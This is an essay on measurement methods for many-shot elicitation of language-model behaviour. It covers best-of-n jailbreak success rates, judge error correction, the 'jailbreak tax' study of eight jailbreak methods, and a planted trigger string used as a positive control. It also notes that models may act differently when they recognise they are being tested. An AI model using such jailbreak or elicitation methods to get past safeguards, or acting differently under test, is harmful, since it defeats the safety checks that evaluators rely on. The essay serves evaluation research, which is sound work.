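Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison of two methods with success rates of 31 and 89 per cent. The first figure came from one response per request and the second from the best of 392. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They conclude that the two figures do not show which method was more effective.

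In the rhyming experiment, suppose the experimenter allows ten tries per question and counts a success if any answer rhymes. A single-try rate of 6.7 per cent is then enough to reach a success rate of one half, and the threshold count falls from 76 to 14.

This calculation assumes that every question has the same chance of success. If the model always rhymed on some questions and never on others, the count would stay at 76 however many tries it had. Real models are somewhere in between. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each request under various sampling settings. The average single-try success rate stayed near 20 per cent under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries varied widely. It was higher under settings where more requests had a small chance of success and fewer had practically none.

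*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives how the success rate grows with the number of tries. If some requests have almost no chance of success, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls slowly, as a power of the number of tries. If every request has at least some minimum chance, that share falls exponentially. Readers therefore can't work out the success rate for ten or a hundred tries from the average single-try rate alone.

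### Curves that turn down

More demonstrations do not always help. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, give several examples. Their scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, include these percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Demonstrations | QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MathQA (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 45.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 54.1 | 30.5 | 35.0 |
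| 256 | 78.0 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| 512 | 76.8 | 58.1 | 23.2 |
| 1,024 | 66.7 | out of memory | out of memory |

On QNLI, the model passes 70 per cent somewhere between 8 and 256 demonstrations and falls back below it by 1,024. On GSM8K, an experimenter who stopped at 256 would have concluded that demonstrations did not help.

The score of 20.3 per cent with no demonstrations is odd, because guessing between two options would score about 50 per cent. Most likely the scoring rejected many answers because they were in the wrong format. In that case, some of the improvement from the first eight demonstrations came from showing the model how to format its answers.

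*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found a similar decline. Every model's performance rose and then fell as examples accumulated, with a sharp drop beyond 900. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that increasing the number of demonstrations from a few to hundreds did not improve performance on some tasks.

Even a few examples can lower a model's performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, compared prompts that contained three successful worked solutions with an instruction to reason step by step. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the solutions raised a small Gemma 4 model's score from 67.7 to 77.9 per cent but lowered a small Ministral 3 model's score from 87.5 to 68.1 per cent.

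One reason for a late decline is that long inputs make some models worse at tasks they can otherwise do. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2 per cent lower than with short inputs. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. All these inputs were well within the length the model officially supports. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

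Performance can drop steeply near the limit of the context window. *LLM2IR* (2026) describes earlier results on finding a hidden password in a long text, where one model with a 128,000-token window succeeded every time at 100,000 tokens but only half the time at 128,000. Arora and colleagues saw many models deteriorate near the end of the window and left the last 10 per cent of the window out of their fits.

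A threshold count can be too high or too low if the model deteriorates as the prompt gets longer. The model may fail to follow demonstrations it would have followed in a shorter prompt, which raises the count or keeps the model from ever reaching the threshold. It may also stop showing its default behaviour, and the experimenter would then attribute the change to the demonstrations, even though any text of that length would have caused it.

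### What the judge accepts

For most behaviours, a person or a program has to decide whether each response counts as the target. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of the judge's mistakes:

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here h is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. In their example, two systems have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. By the formula, h and f must be 76 and 16 per cent for the first system and 90 and 30 per cent for the second.

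With those error rates, the measured rate in the rhyming experiment would reach one half when the true rate was 57 per cent in one case and 33 per cent in the other. Two models that respond identically to demonstrations would then have threshold counts of about 89 and 49.

Simple rules can be worse than a model judge. Halder and colleagues found higher success rates when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success than when they asked a language model to judge.

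The questions may not test the target behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published test set had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A model that answers such requests by default will seem to need no demonstrations.

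A judge can also accept an answer that is far below the model's normal standard. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this drop in quality with questions whose answers are easy to check, mainly arithmetic and multiple-choice biology. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse these questions through the system prompt or fine-tuning, then used eight jailbreak methods to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to sound harmful, so that its own safety training made it refuse. To rule out mistakes caused by the strange wording, they kept only problems that the model could solve when the same sums were about harmless things like unicorns.

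They compare the accuracy of the answers they elicited with the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of elicited answers) / normal accuracy

The accuracy of elicited answers excludes refusals, so a method that rarely gets an answer can still have a low tax. Many-shot prompts with up to 200 examples reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy only a little, but they got an answer to fewer than 20 per cent of the biology questions. The most damaging method, which has another language model rewrite the request, had a tax of about 91 per cent on the GSM8K problems. The model normally solved 93.9 per cent of them, but only about 8 per cent of the answers elicited this way were right.

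How often a method got an answer did not reliably predict how much accuracy the model lost, and larger models did not lose less. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some methods got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

The threshold count can therefore be much higher when answers must be correct as well as show the behaviour. Suppose a model normally explains correctly why the sea is salty, but gets the explanation wrong in 30 per cent of its rhyming answers. If the experimenter requires both rhyme and a correct explanation, the threshold count for one half rises from 76 to about 134.

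### Behaviours that never appear

If a behaviour has not reached the required rate by the longest prompt tested, the experimenter has only a lower bound, such as "more than 256 shots". The context window often limits prompt length, but hardware can too. Ou and colleagues ran out of memory at 1,024 demonstrations on five of the seven datasets they used with Qwen2.5-7B.

Even the lower bound depends on the number of trials. Kaur notes that zero successes in 520 independent trials put the true rate below 0.57 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit. An experimenter who sees no rhyme in 100 answers at 256 shots can therefore be confident that the rate there is below about 3 per cent. That rules out a rate of 10 per cent, but not one of 1 per cent, which would produce no rhymes in 100 answers 37 per cent of the time.

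Trials that share a question template or a set of demonstrations tend to give similar results, so they are often less independent than they look. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group that shares material and ρ is the correlation within the group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 trials carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

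Averaging only the example sets that reached the threshold also makes a behaviour look easier to elicit than it is. Suppose six of ten example sets reach the threshold at counts of 40, 60, 70, 90, 110 and 180, and the other four have not reached it by 256. The average of the six known counts is 92, but the median of all ten is 145. The experimenter can calculate this median without knowing the four missing counts because they are all above 256.

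### A measurement procedure

An experimenter who wants to know how many demonstrations make a model rhyme can avoid many of these errors by writing down the required rate, the number of tries, the sampling settings and the scoring rule before collecting any results. Kaur recommends publishing this plan so that nobody can choose a criterion after seeing which one makes the best story. The required rate is still somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to report counts for rates of 10, 50 and 80 per cent.

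Next comes the judge. The experimenter labels a sample of responses by hand, drawn from every model and from both short and long prompts, and uses it to estimate h and f. Rearranging the earlier formula then corrects the rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

Where an objective test exists, comparing the quality of the answers with that of the model's normal work shows whether the prompt has made them worse. Neither step settles disagreements about what counts as the behaviour, such as whether a half-rhyme is a rhyme.

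The final measurement should use questions that were not used to develop the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had language models write and revise instructions. Three of the four methods consistently improved scores on the questions used to select the instructions, but on new questions the best of those three significantly outperformed simple prompts in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and task. A steering prompt tuned and tested on the same questions would also look more effective than it is. The experimenter should also run the questions with nothing added, to find any that already produce rhyme.

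The experimenter then draws several sets of demonstrations at random and puts each set in several orders. Dai and Patel's results show how much order can matter, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) argues that it still matters when a prompt contains many worked solutions. Using ten sets in five orders each would show how much the count varies with the demonstrations drawn and their order. It would not reveal a bias shared by all the sets, such as every demonstration coming from the same narrow category.

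Neutral controls show how much of the change comes from length. For each prompt with rhyming demonstrations, the experimenter makes another of the same token length but with prose answers. If the model starts rhyming or writing nonsense after 20,000 tokens of prose, the rhyming examples were not the cause. Prose answers are evidence for the default behaviour, so a second control with unrelated text is useful. These controls cannot show whether a long prompt weakens the model's response to demonstrations. To test that, the experimenter can keep the total length fixed and vary how many of the examples rhyme, although the prose examples may counteract the effect of the rhyming ones.

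The experimenter should also record log-probabilities, which can change before the success rate does and can take little compute to collect. Arora and colleagues built 50 long prompts for each model and dataset and stored the probability of every demonstrated response as the model processed each prompt. One pass over a prompt with 256 demonstrations gives a measurement for every number of preceding demonstrations from 0 to 255. These measurements don't require a judge, but for long answers the experimenter also needs sampled responses.

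An estimate from a curve fitted to the rates at all the counts depends less on one lucky sample than the first count that passes. The experimenter should try more than one formula, especially when extrapolating. If the rate declines in long prompts, a formula that can only rise will fit badly, and the experimenter should use a more flexible one or state which part of the range the fit covers.

The count is less certain when the curve is shallower. Suppose 50 out of 100 independent answers rhyme at 76 shots. The 95 per cent interval for the log-odds is then about 0.57 bits either way. In the invented experiment, the curve rises by 1.6 bits per doubling at that point, so the interval for the count runs from about 60 to 97. If the curve rose by only half a bit per doubling, the interval would run from about 35 to 166. When answers share demonstrations, the experimenter can get a more realistic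 interval by repeatedly resampling whole example sets, with all their answers, and refitting the curve each time. Sets that never reach the required rate stay in the results as "more than 256".

Counts for suffixes and other optimised inputs also need a stated search budget, including any restarts and the lengths tried. A failed search is more informative if the experimenter knows how often the same search succeeds when a working input exists. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. For suffixes, this could be a copy of the model trained to rhyme whenever the prompt contains a particular five-token string. If the search finds a working string in nine out of ten runs on the copy, a failed run on the original reduces the odds that a working five-token suffix exists by a factor of ten. If it succeeds in only one run out of ten, a failure reduces them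 by 10 per cent. Planted strings may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so these figures are approximate.

The same applies to people who write steering prompts. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the results of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Several writers starting from scratch would give a better idea of how short a prompt can be, though someone else might still find a shorter one.

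Some errors remain after these steps. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and if the positive control does not, the test would look more sensitive than it is. Estimates of the starting probability and the evidence per shot still depend on the formula. The result also applies only to the kind of questions tested. When Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, the test requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the test sets resemble real attempts at misuse.
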